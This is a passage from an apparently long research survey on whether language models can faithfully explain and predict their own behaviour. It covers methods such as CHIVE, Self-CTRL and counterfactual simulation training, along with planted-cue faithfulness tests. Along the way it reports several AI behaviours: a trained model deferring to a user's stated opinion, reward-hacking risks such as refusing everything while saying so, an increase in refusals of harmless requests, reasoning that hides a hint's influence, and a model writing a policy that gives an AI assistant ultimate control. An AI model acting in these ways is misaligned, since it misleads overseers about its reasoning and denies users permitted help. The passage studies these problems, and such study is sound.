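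The model's advantage was larger in the other two tests, but neither included a closely related model for comparison. In one, the researchers replaced part of Qwen3-8B's internal activity and asked how its output would change. Qwen3-8B gave the exact answer 64.0 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 54.1 percent. In the other, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and asked how the answer would change without it. Qwen3-8B was exactly right 83.4 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 58.1 percent. Before training, Qwen3-8B had scored 8.9 percent on this test.

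### Explanations that keep up with changing behaviour

Training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves. The training explanations describe the original model, so they may no longer be true of the model learning from them. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) used this mismatch to test whether a model learns to describe itself or only to reproduce its training explanations.

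They recorded how removing a cue changed Qwen3-8B's answers and trained the model to describe these effects. In one task, the cue was a hint in a multiple-choice question. In another, it was a system prompt that presented a personal story in either the first or the third person, and the model had to judge whether the storyteller had behaved badly. In the third, it was a user's stated role, which could affect whether the model refused a request. The training minimised

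average of −log *p*(*e* | *q*) + *λ* × average KL divergence from the original model's behaviour.

Here *q* is a question about the effect of removing the cue, and *e* is the correct answer for the original model. The second term, called behavioural regularisation, penalises the model, with weight *λ*, for changing how it responds to ordinary inputs.

The penalty limited changes in behaviour but did not prevent them all. Suppose the original model chose A with a hint and B without it, while the trained model chooses B both times. The explanation used in training would be that the answer changes to B when the hint is removed, but the correct explanation for the trained model is that the answer stays at B. When the two explanations conflicted in this way, the model's explanations fitted its current behaviour 79 percent of the time for hints, 82 percent for personal stories and 63 percent for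 refusals. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better.

A possible reason is that the penalty keeps the model's behaviour consistent with the training explanations, so the model can learn to produce them by reusing the computation that produces its answers. To check this, Guo and colleagues copied internal activity from one prompt to another, one position at a time, and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. Positions that strongly affected one tended to affect the other, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

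They also varied the share of training explanations that were true of the model as it changed. Coupling appeared when at least 70 percent were true, but not at 60 percent. It also appeared when all the explanations came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though only 53 percent of these were correct for the original Qwen model. The share of true explanations therefore cannot be the only condition. The false explanations in the first test were random, whereas Llama's errors may have followed patterns that did less harm. A test with different learning rates also gave evidence against a simple link between this share and coupling.

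The coupling between explanations and behaviour extended to behaviour that the model learned separately. Guo and colleagues trained a model to answer nonsense questions about invented things, without training it to explain those answers. It then correctly described the effect of removing a hint for 90.5 percent of these questions and 79.8 percent of new ones. A model without the nonsense training predicted these effects no better than chance. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than a comparison with an unrelated model, because the answers were in neither the training explanations nor the original model.

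But each model learned only one kind of task, and every question specified which cue to consider. Someone who asks a model to explain a decision usually doesn't know which part of the input mattered.

### Looking for the causes of unexpected behaviour

*Would this change your answer?* studies cases where nobody knows the cause of a model's behaviour beforehand. It introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a method that finds odd behaviour in real conversations and tests possible causes by changing the prompt.

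The researchers first have a model respond 30 times to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real users. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 percent of the responses. It then investigates the cause by making 10 to 15 changes to the prompt, one after another, and collecting new responses each time. A separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs. A judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause, and the researchers keep only well-supported investigations. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars.

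For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short computer function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. The original names had apparently caused the mistake.

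In another case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. But when the investigator moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

The researchers take the correct answers from the measured effects of changes to the prompt, not from the investigator's explanations, which may be wrong or incomplete. Each test item is a claim that a particular change would alter how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they include only true claims where the effect was at least 50 points and false claims where it was at most 15. The false claims are difficult because they come from ideas the investigator had thought worth testing.

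### Does reading a model's internal activity help?

An outsider with access to a model's internal activity might be able to use any information it contains about the causes of the model's behaviour. The researchers tested this with three tools. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. A natural-language autoencoder describes that activity in words. A sparse autoencoder lists the active features, each with a short description.

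Predictors judged the claims about Gemma-3-27B after reading the conversation, with or without one of these tools. The table shows the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
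| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Tests on Qwen3-8B also showed no benefit. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, but this made no difference.

The predictors did use the tools' output. Depending on the tool, it changed Claude Opus 4.8's judgement on 8 to 16 percent of the claims, usually towards expecting no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims but rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones. The descriptions often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the true claims. Their weaker clues added almost nothing to what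 the predictor could already learn from the conversation.

The same kinds of tools have helped investigators find behaviour deliberately trained into a model. In those cases, the tools often revealed a concept that appeared nowhere in the prompt, such as a secret word. The cause of naturally occurring behaviour is usually visible in the prompt, but it is hard to tell which of the prompt's many parts matters. The researchers also did not let the predictors alter the model's internal activity, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result the predictors were supposed to predict. The result therefore shows only that these three tools did not extract useful information, and a better tool might.

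### Training a model to predict the effect of an edit

The researchers then trained two models on CHIVE's results to say, after a conversation, whether a particular change to the prompt would have changed their behaviour. Qwen3-8B learned from about 37,000 claims from investigations by Claude Opus. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B learned from about 40,000 claims from its investigations of itself, so it had no help from a stronger investigator.

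On new investigations, both models improved substantially and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations. They did so even on conversations from PETRI, an automated tool that tests models for harmful behaviour and was not used in their training.

The training also carried over to planted hints, which it had not included. These were either a user's opinion on whether the person who wrote an online post had behaved badly, or a clue to an exam question, such as a professor's supposed view of the right answer. The models had to say whether their answer would change without the hint. The accuracies below are calculated from the published rates of correct and incorrect "yes" answers, and guessing would give 50 percent.

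| Model whose answers are in question | Type of hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | Exam clue | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | User's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Exam clue | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered "yes" and the larger model usually answered "no". After training, the larger model still tended to answer "no", which kept its accuracy low even though it had become better at telling the two kinds of case apart.

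Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The larger model became better at recognising when a hint had influenced it, but Qwen3-8B did not. On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

A model trained on thousands of examples of its own behaviour may predict that behaviour well without any privileged access. The researchers therefore trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 24,000 claims about themselves and the same number about each other. Each model predicted the effects of the changes on the other just as well as the other model did itself. Li and colleagues had found a clear advantage for self-prediction with nearly the same two models, but only for a single type of hint.

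The researchers suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that it may take more data to appear when the behaviour is so varied. Both models may still have been learning the target's general habits, which an outsider can learn equally well. Drift from the original behaviour is a less likely explanation, because Qwen3-8B's predictions did not improve when the researchers added a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged.

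## What happens when models are trained to give predictive explanations?

The models trained on CHIVE's experiments learned from the measured effects of changes to a prompt. Training can also use an explanation's score directly, so that nobody has to supply a correct explanation. The model writes several explanations, and a predictor uses each one to predict the model's behaviour on another input. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the explanations that led to good predictions. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a numerical score, the reward, instead of copying examples. Other rewards are possible. Anwar and colleagues, for example, also use the mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output.

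### Two ways to raise the score

Suppose the loan model states the rule "I decline applicants who earn less than twice what they want to borrow", but approves someone who earns 24,000 and asks for 20,000. A predictor who believes the rule gets this case wrong. Training can remove the mismatch by changing either the stated rule or the decision, and the reward is the same either way.

Pres and colleagues make this choice explicit in Self-CTRL, short for Self-Consistency Training with Reinforcement Learning. The model writes an explanation *e* in one conversation and produces a behaviour *b* in another, without seeing the first. A function *φ*(*e*, *b*) scores how well the two match. To raise the expected score, training moves the model's parameters in the direction

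average of [∇ log *p*(*b*) + ∇ log *p*(*e*)] × *φ*(*e*, *b*),

where ∇ log *p* is the direction that makes a text more likely. The first term makes behaviour that fits the explanations more likely, and the second does the same for explanations that fit the behaviour. Pres and colleagues can use either term alone, which they call behaviour training and explanation training, or mix the two.

Whether training should change the explanation or the decisions depends on what the explanation is for. If the bank wants to find out how its model decides, training should change only the explanation, but if the rule is the bank's official policy, training should change the decisions. When training can change both, the model may also drift towards decisions that are easy to predict, such as declining everyone and saying so.

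### A reward for reasoning that helps a predictor

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) applies the idea to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The method starts with pairs of questions, an original and a counterfactual, each with two possible answers. In one version, the original contains a planted cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the counterfactual is the same question without the cue. In the other, a language model writes a related question as the counterfactual, for example by asking about the least of something instead of the most. Hase and Potts keep only the related questions on which the reference model and the predictor disagree about the right answer, so that the predictor has to rely on the reasoning.

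The reference model answers both the original question and the counterfactual. The same language model then twice predicts the reference model's answer to the counterfactual, like the predictor in the loan test. It sees the original question and answer when it acts as the outcome-only simulator, and also sees the reasoning when it acts as the reasoning simulator.

When the reasoning simulator is wrong, an untrained copy of the reference model is given both of the model's answers and rewrites the reasoning. If a cue changed the answer, the rewritten text first argues for the answer the model gives without the cue, then states that the model is switching because of the cue. The copy tries up to ten times, stopping once the simulator predicts correctly. This succeeds almost every time for cues but at best 70 to 80 percent of the time for general questions, so for those Hase and Potts also sample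 16 pieces of reasoning per question and look for good ones.

Training then minimises

−*R* log *p*(good) − 0.4 *R* log(1 − *p*(bad)),

leaving out a small constant that keeps the second logarithm finite. "Good" is reasoning, with its answer, that led to a correct forecast, and "bad" is reasoning that did not. The weight *R* is 5 when the two simulators disagree, so the training concentrates on cases in which the reasoning made a difference. Hase and Potts also train the model on some of its own answers to counterfactual questions, to stop those answers from drifting. They repeat the whole procedure for up to six rounds.

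### Planted cues and general questions

With a planted cue, the simulator's task amounts to recognising whether the cue changed the answer. Accuracy is a poor measure here. If cues change the answer in 20 percent of cases, a simulator that never expects a change is right 80 percent of the time. Hase and Potts therefore use the G-mean,

√(share of changes recognised × share of non-changes recognised),

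which is zero for that simulator.

For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, training raised the G-mean by 35 points on a broad set of exam questions and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On one of these, the simulator recognised 12 percent of the changes before training and 87 percent afterwards, with false alarms below 3 percent. The outcome-only simulator hardly improved, so the gain came from the reasoning. Training on exam questions also improved a smaller model by 28 to 47 points on three datasets it had not been trained on. Describing the test in the prompt improved another model, Qwen3-235B, by 11 points, compared with 36 from training.

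In one case, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and added that she thought the answer was no. gpt-oss-120b answered no both before and after training, although it answered yes when her opinion was left out. Before training, it reasoned that the offence was minor. After training, it argued for yes and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The reward does not discourage giving in to the user, as long as the reasoning makes it predictable.

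On general questions, forecasts improved by only about 2 points, and part of that gain came from the model's answers becoming more consistent, not from the reasoning. This consistency also improved the outcome-only simulator on two of the four datasets. On the other two, the reasoning simulator's lead over the outcome-only simulator grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3.0 on the other. The broad set of exam questions showed no gain.

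The figures of 35 and 2 points are not directly comparable, because the first is in G-mean and the second in accuracy. But if cues changed the answer in 20 percent of cases, recognising 87 percent of the changes instead of 12 percent would raise accuracy by 15 points, which is still far more than 2. *Would this change your answer?* cites the difference as evidence that strong results with planted hints may overstate how well a method works in general.

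One likely reason is that the model can see a planted cue but can't tell what will change in a general question. Hase and Potts tested this by moving the cue from the original question to the counterfactual. The model then had to explain how it would react to a cue it had not yet seen, and with six possible cues, it could only guess which one to discuss. Explaining a loan decision poses a similar problem if the next applicant might differ in any entry.

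The training also largely failed for cues against an answer, such as a fake comment that marks an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose from 34 to 72 percent for cues in favour of an answer but only from 53 to 57 percent for cues against one. The model had trained on the same four opposing cues and learned to handle them perfectly on the training questions, but not on new ones. Hase and Potts suspect that the difficulty is with negation, which language models have handled badly in the past.

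### Stating the bias of a coin

The reward in these experiments depends on how a language model reads a text, but Pres and colleagues also study a task where a formula can calculate the reward. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. When asked to flip a coin, the model writes a series of heads and tails. It also learned to state the chance of heads for 50 of the coins, while for the rest it was trained only on flips.

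The reward for a stated chance *q* is the average log-likelihood of the model's own flips. For *h* heads and *t* tails, it is

[*h* log *q* + *t* log(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*h* + *t*).

If we use base-2 logarithms and reverse the sign, this is the number of bits per flip that a receiver who believed the statement would need. Suppose the model writes 100 flips, 80 of which are heads.

| Stated chance of heads | Bits for each head | Bits for each tail | Total bits |
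|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.74 | 0.51 | 149 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 72 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 79 |

The best statement is the actual share of heads. At each step, the model proposes ten values, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The model is not given the coin's true bias. A penalty keeps the flips as they were, so training changes only the statements.

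Pres and colleagues trained the model this way on 40 of the 50 coins for which it had seen only flips, and kept the other ten for testing. They measured success by *R*², which is 1 if every statement is correct and 0 if they are no better than giving the average for every coin. On the ten test coins, *R*² against the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had learned the true biases of all 90 other coins did no better, at 0.62.

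The test coins are evenly spaced between 0.1 and 0.9. If the model's flips follow the true biases, an *R*² of 0.64 corresponds to a typical error of about 15 percentage points, down from 22. For a coin with 80 heads, that could mean stating 0.65, in which case encoding the flips would take 80 bits instead of 72. The improvement is real but incomplete, and ten coins are a small test. The model also has to get only one number right, and the question makes clear which one.

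### Rules about refusing requests

The second Self-CTRL task is closer to ordinary self-explanation. The same Llama model described in two or three sentences how it handles a category of requests, such as those involving personal information. It had to state what it would refuse, what it would write and under what conditions. Separately, it responded to individual requests from that category.

Pres and colleagues couldn't use a formula to check whether a response followed a rule written in ordinary language, so they used a jury of eight copies of the model. They told four copies to judge by a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and the other four to reject one. Each juror decided whether the response followed the rule, and the average of their verdicts was the reward. Pres and colleagues expected a vague rule to divide the jurors.

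To test the rules, an auditor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) read each one and wrote new requests that, under the rule, the model should refuse or answer. Before training, the model refused 36 percent of the requests it should have refused. After explanation training, it refused 92 percent of them and answered 99 percent of the requests it should have answered.

This test has no baseline, and training changed what the rules covered. When asked about human control over AI, the trained model gave a rule against explaining how to hack credit card systems or describing suicide methods. It then wrote a company policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over product priorities, which didn't break that rule. An auditor testing such a rule will ask for something extreme. For a trained rule about pandemics, the auditor asked how to engineer a highly contagious virus, which almost any chat model would refuse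 to explain. So part of the rise to 92 percent probably comes from easier requests.

A second test does have a baseline. Gemini wrote 400 borderline requests and predicted, with and without the rule, whether the model would refuse them. The accuracies with the rule are calculated from the other two columns.

| Training | Accuracy without rule | Accuracy with rule | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 71% | −9% |
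| Explanation training | 73.2% | 95% | 81% |
| Behaviour training | 78.5% | 72% | −29% |

Explanation training made the rules much more informative. But much of the gain might come from conveying that the model answers nearly every borderline request, which an auditor would expect from a rule that forbids only extreme harms. If so, the sentence "I answer almost everything" would help the auditor about as much. Adding that sentence as a third condition would show how much more the rules convey than the sentence does.

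Behaviour training instead reduced the model's compliance with harmful requests, from 15.0 to 0.5 percent on HarmBench, a standard set of such requests. The model also refused more harmless requests, 10 percent compared with 1 to 3 percent before. Mixed training was a compromise, with an NSG of 66 percent and harmful compliance of 3.5 percent.

The table shows that behaviour training made the model easier to predict, but only for an auditor who did not read the rule. Pres and colleagues think this is because the untrained rules were vague. Changing its behaviour to satisfy a vague rule pushed the model towards the general caution that an auditor expects anyway, so it became safer but no better at describing itself.

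### What the reward can wrongly favour

Predictable behaviour earns a high reward even if it is worse. In the coin task, a model that always wrote heads and stated a chance of 0.99 would need only about 1.5 bits for 100 flips, while a model that imitated a coin with 80 heads and stated its chance accurately would need 72. Without the penalty on changed flips, training both sides together could therefore teach the model to stop imitating the coins. In the refusal task, a model could similarly refuse everything and say so. To guard against this, Pres and colleagues used a second judge to penalise refusals that the rule did not require. They also checked the model's score on exam questions, which changed by no more than about two points. Hase and Potts likewise found that accuracy fell by only one or two points.

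Subtracting the predictor's success without the explanation removes the reward for being predictable, but it rewards being unpredictable instead. A loan model can then score well by making odd decisions and announcing them, while it gets no credit for sensible decisions that anyone could foresee. Hase and Potts encountered a version of this problem. The outcome-only simulator seldom expects a cue to have changed the answer, so the model's reasoning usually makes a difference to the prediction only when the model followed the cue. Giving those cases more weight trains the model to report that it followed the cue, but also to follow it. They found that a weight of 5 kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large enough models and that a higher weight can increase it. Holding behaviour fixed while training only the explanation would avoid both problems.

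An explanation can also match behaviour by being vague. In early versions of Self-CTRL, the model often gave the rule "be safe" for every category. This may have been true by the model's own idea of safety, but a reader couldn't tell from it which requests the model refuses. Asking for specific criteria and using a divided jury helped. Pres and colleagues wanted the jurors to predict responses from the rule, but the small model did this badly, so they asked the jurors only whether a response was compatible with the rule. They call this their biggest limitation. A rule can be compatible with a response that it gives no reason to expect, as the policy about product priorities shows.

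The requests also have to include cases on both sides of a rule. Qwen3-8B answered nearly everything from the start, so vague and precise rules earned similar rewards, and its explanations improved little. Vagueness is less of a problem in Hase and Potts's method, where the simulator chooses between two answers. But a vague text still counts as good if the simulator would have been right without it.

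Neither reward subtracts the explanation's length, although a full description length would. When Hase and Potts used reinforcement learning without rewriting, the reasoning grew from 137 to 187 words on average. With rewriting, it stayed about the same length, at 133 words, and worked better on new cues. Pres and colleagues avoided the problem by limiting the rules to a few sentences.

A different reward can make explanations too short. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question, then rewarded two small models for mentioning the insertion if it had changed their answer and for leaving it out if it had not. The correlation between whether the models mentioned an insertion and whether it had influenced their answer rose from near zero to between 0.40 and 0.66. Half of the insertions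 in the data had changed the answer, so always or never mentioning them would have scored no better than chance. The explanations became shorter, especially when they left the insertion out, since a model that writes less has fewer chances to mention it wrongly. Cheah and colleagues also checked whether the models copied the question to guarantee a mention, and found no significant increase in copying.

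They did not check how much the models' answers changed during training. They had used the original models to label which insertions mattered, and they point out that part of the gain could come from answers shifting towards those old labels. Guo and colleagues found that explanations can keep up with changed behaviour even when the labels are fixed, but only in models whose training limited the change.

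Finally, an explanation may help one predictor but no others. Hase and Potts tried several simulators, but each experiment used the same one for the reward and the test. Their simulator never learns from the explanations, which makes a private code less likely, but the model could still learn phrases that only this simulator responds to. Pres and colleagues trained with a jury of Llama models and tested with Gemini, which is better evidence that the rules mean the same thing to other predictors, though Gemini is only one. The explanations trained on CHIVE's investigations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones, so with a single test predictor, that training could have looked like a success or a failure depending on which predictor was used.

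## Is an explanation that predicts behaviour also a faithful one?

When Hase and Potts train a model, they label its reasoning as faithful if it leads their simulator to predict the model's behaviour correctly. This rule is convenient for training, but it assumes that the explanations that help prediction are the faithful ones. A predictor may get a great deal of help from a false explanation and none from a true one.

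### Two senses of faithfulness

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its decision, from causal faithfulness, whether the decision depended on the explanation's text. Only text that comes before the answer can have caused it. In "Decline. The income was too low", the explanation comes after the answer, so it may be faithful in the explanatory sense but cannot be in the causal one.

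Reasoning before the answer can describe a decision without causing it. Suppose the loan model compares the income with the loan as soon as it reads the application, and would decline the application no matter what it wrote next. If it then writes that the income is too low for the loan, the description is accurate, but deleting it would not change the decision. The model might instead need to write a string of meaningless symbols to reach its answer. Those symbols would help cause the decision, but a reader would learn nothing from them about why the application was declined.

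The loan test assesses only explanatory faithfulness. The predictor uses what the text conveys about the deciding factors, and it receives the same text whether or not that text caused the original decision. To find out whether it did, an experimenter has to change the text and see whether the decision changes.

In their online summary, Mayne and colleagues give a reason for concentrating on explanatory faithfulness. As models improve, they can do more of their reasoning internally before writing anything, so fewer of their explanations will cause their answers. People will still want to know whether those explanations are accurate.

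### True explanations that don't help

Mills and colleagues argue that an explanation that is both wholly faithful and complete must predict the model's behaviour. Most explanations leave something out, and some are hard to read, so a true explanation can fail a prediction test.

A faithful explanation may be too technical to help the predictor. The model's parameters, for instance, determine every decision but would mean nothing to a loan officer. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that an accurate account of the decision process can be too technical to act on.

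The cause may also never come up again. Suppose the applicant typed the income as "24.000" and the model read it as 24. The explanation "I read the income as 24" would be true, but if the other 100 applications all give incomes in the usual format, it helps only by giving the predictor a reason not to rely on the original refusal. Chance can cause a similar problem. Mayne and colleagues point out that an explanation can be faithful to its own run and still not predict the next.

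An incomplete explanation can even make forecasts worse. Suppose the model declines everyone who earns less than 25,000 and also everyone with a missed payment. The original applicant has both problems. The explanation "The income was too low" is true, and the low income was enough by itself for the model to decline the application. But a predictor who reads it will expect the model to approve the same applicant with a higher income, when the model would still decline them because of the missed payment.

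A low score does not prove that an explanation is false. A more capable predictor might be able to use it, and changing one entry at a time might reveal a second cause that the explanation left out.

### False explanations that help

Now suppose the form also asks for a postcode, and the model declines everyone from certain postcodes, whatever they earn. It explains each refusal with "The income was too low." Of 100 test applications, 50 come from those postcodes, and 45 of these 50 applicants have low incomes, as do 5 of the other 50. A predictor who believes the explanation forecasts a refusal for every low income and an approval for everyone else. This gets 90 right, compared with 50 by guessing. If the predictor states a confidence of 0.9 each time, the total surprisal falls from 100 bits to about 47.

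The ten errors are the applications in which income and postcode suggest different decisions. In a test made up only of such applications, the predictor would get every forecast wrong. The true explanation would have given 100 correct forecasts in the ordinary test, only ten more than the predictor got. Nobody would notice the difference unless they thought of postcode as an alternative explanation.

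The way the experimenter builds the counterfactual inputs determines whether a test exposes the false explanation. If only the income changes, the model keeps declining, and the explanation predicts the wrong decision. Real records are more natural, but they preserve the link between income and postcode that lets the false explanation predict the model's decisions. Mayne and colleagues use pairs that can differ in two entries, so a cause and its stand-in may change together.

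Mills and colleagues put unfamiliar phrases in their test questions partly to favour faithful explanations. A predictor can often guess the model's answers to familiar inputs by interpolating between known answers, but for new inputs it should need an accurate account of the model's reasoning. This works only if the new phrases separate the true cause of the model's answers from features that usually occur with it.

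Some explanations help predict a model's behaviour without being about the model. Mills and colleagues imagine a method that explains each answer to a calculus question with a lesson in calculus. If the model usually gets such questions right, the lesson helps the predictor solve them and so predict the model's answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that helps users judge whether a model's answers are correct. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the more sensible-looking explanations, so they make better judgements, although the highlighted text has nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better performance by users is not evidence of faithfulness.

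### Same answers, different workings

An explanation could predict a model's behaviour on every possible input and still misdescribe the reasoning behind it. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many faithfulness tests, including forward simulation, assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They call this the model assumption, and they state it so that it can be debated, without endorsing it.

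An explanation can predict a model's behaviour without being faithful. One loan model might double the requested loan and compare the result with the applicant's income, while another might look up each application in an enormous table containing the same decisions. The explanation "I decline applicants who earn less than twice what they want to borrow" predicts both models' decisions equally well, but it accurately describes only the first model's process.

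One reply is that a difference between the models doesn't matter if it never changes the output. This is reasonable for someone who cares only about the decisions, since every applicant gets the same result from both models. It is less reasonable if the bank plans to change the model. Further training on a few new decisions might change only those entries in the table, but it might change the calculation for every applicant.

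The reply also assumes that the models agree on every input, but a real test covers only some of them. A form with ten entries and four possible values for each allows 1,048,576 different applications. If two models disagree on one application in 1,000, there is a 37 percent chance that a random test of 1,000 applications will show no difference between them.

Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to be faithful everywhere, because an explanation is an approximation and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful explanations are for a particular task or range of inputs. Prediction scores suit this approach because an experimenter can calculate one for each task or range.

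### Planted cues

The best-known alternative is the planted-cue test, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. An explanation counts as unfaithful if it leaves out a cue that changed the answer. The advantage over a prediction test is that the experimenter knows one true cause of the answer.

The test works only on models that follow the cues. According to Mayne and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 began to ignore them reliably, and Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing in that model's system card that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. Testing whether explanations predict behaviour avoids it, because even a very capable model should change its answer when a relevant fact changes.

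Cues still change some models' answers. Hase and Potts found that their training cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answers 35 percent of the time, and their held-out test cues did so 16 percent of the time. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models 498 questions with five kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of all combinations of model, question and hint.

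Young's main finding is that the share of reasoning classed as faithful depends on what counts as mentioning a hint. Young graded the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning in three ways. A list of 38 text patterns classed 74.4 percent as faithful. When a panel of three language models also judged the cases the patterns had missed, the figure rose to 82.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, classed 69.7 percent as faithful.

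The graders disagreed most about hints that gave the user's opinion. The patterns and panel together accepted 97.3 percent of these cases, while Claude accepted 53.9 percent. A model may mention such a hint without admitting to relying on it, for example by writing "the user thinks it is B" and then arguing for B as if it had reached that view independently.

The choice of grader also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first when graded by the patterns and panel but seventh when graded by Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two gradings was 0.67.

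A prediction test needs no such grader, because the experimenter can compare each forecast with what the model does. But the agreement among Mayne and colleagues' five predictors corresponds to an average pairwise rank correlation of 0.69, so rankings by prediction are about as sensitive to the choice of predictor as Young's rankings are to the choice of grader.

Cue tests also cover only one cause at a time. A model that learns to report planted cues may be no better at describing its other reasons. Hase and Potts trained separate models on cues and on general questions and found no transfer between the two.

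### Do explanations mention what matters?

Another type of test inserts a random word into the input. In the original version, an explanation fails if the word changed the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it. Siegel and colleagues noticed that a model could pass every time by repeating its whole input as its explanation, so in their 2024 paper they measure the correlation between how far each insertion shifts the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word.

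The two versions can give opposite results. When Llama 2 70B explained its answers to commonsense questions, it left out a decisive word in 24 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for a task about pairs of sentences. The commonsense explanations scored better on this measure but worse on correlation, at 0.08 compared with 0.41, probably because they repeated much of the question and so mentioned decisive and harmless words alike.

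Correlation has its own weakness, which Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, analyse. Let *T* be the share of decisive insertions that the explanations mention, *F* the share of harmless insertions that they mention, and *k* the number of decisive insertions divided by the number of harmless ones. If an insertion counts as decisive only when it changes the answer, the correlation is

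√*k* (*T* − *F*) ÷ √[(*Tk* + *F*)((1 − *T*)*k* + 1 − *F*)].

Inserting random words seldom changes an answer. On one of the three tasks, only 1.4 percent of the insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer. The table applies the formula to two invented sets of explanations.

| Explanations | Decisive words mentioned | Harmless words mentioned | Correlation if 1.4% are decisive | Correlation if 50% are decisive |
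|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40% | 5% | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Long | 90% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.44 |

The ranking depends on the insertions as well as the explanations. The short explanations score twice as high as the long ones when decisive words are rare, even though they leave out most of what mattered, but the long ones score slightly higher when decisive words are common.

To get around this, Siegel and colleagues asked for explanations with four different instructions about length and with none. They plotted *T* against *F* for each of the five conditions and measured the area under the outline of the points. The area is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about which words mattered and 1 if they identify those words perfectly. Padding matters less in a prediction test, because copying the application into the explanation gives the predictor no new information.

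Such tests can detect causes that a prediction test would miss. Qwen 2.5 72B read about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and had to judge whether the text implied that the man was outdoors. It gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8 percent. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", it gave "yes" a probability of 93.8 percent and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. A predictor tested on ordinary sentences would probably never discover that "greyish" had changed the answer.

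*Walk the Talk?* tests whole concepts instead of single words. Its method could catch the false explanation in the postcode example, but only if the postcode is one of those concepts.

### Changing the reasoning

Researchers test causal faithfulness by removing or altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) does this partly with masks that control which parts of the text a model can use when it answers. It checks its measures against a hint test on two models, Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Some of the measures ranked the two models in the opposite order from the hint test. A meaningless measure would have a 50% chance of ranking two models correctly, so getting the order right is only weak evidence that a measure works.

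When a model's written reasoning strongly affects its answer, the model relied on that reasoning, but how much it relies on it may depend more on how difficult the task is than on how accurate the reasoning is. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compared languages with more and less training data. On questions that test knowledge, three of the four models relied more on their written reasoning in languages with less data. A loan model that can decide an easy case without writing anything would score badly on a test of reliance, even if its reasoning described the decision perfectly.

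### Where the tests agree

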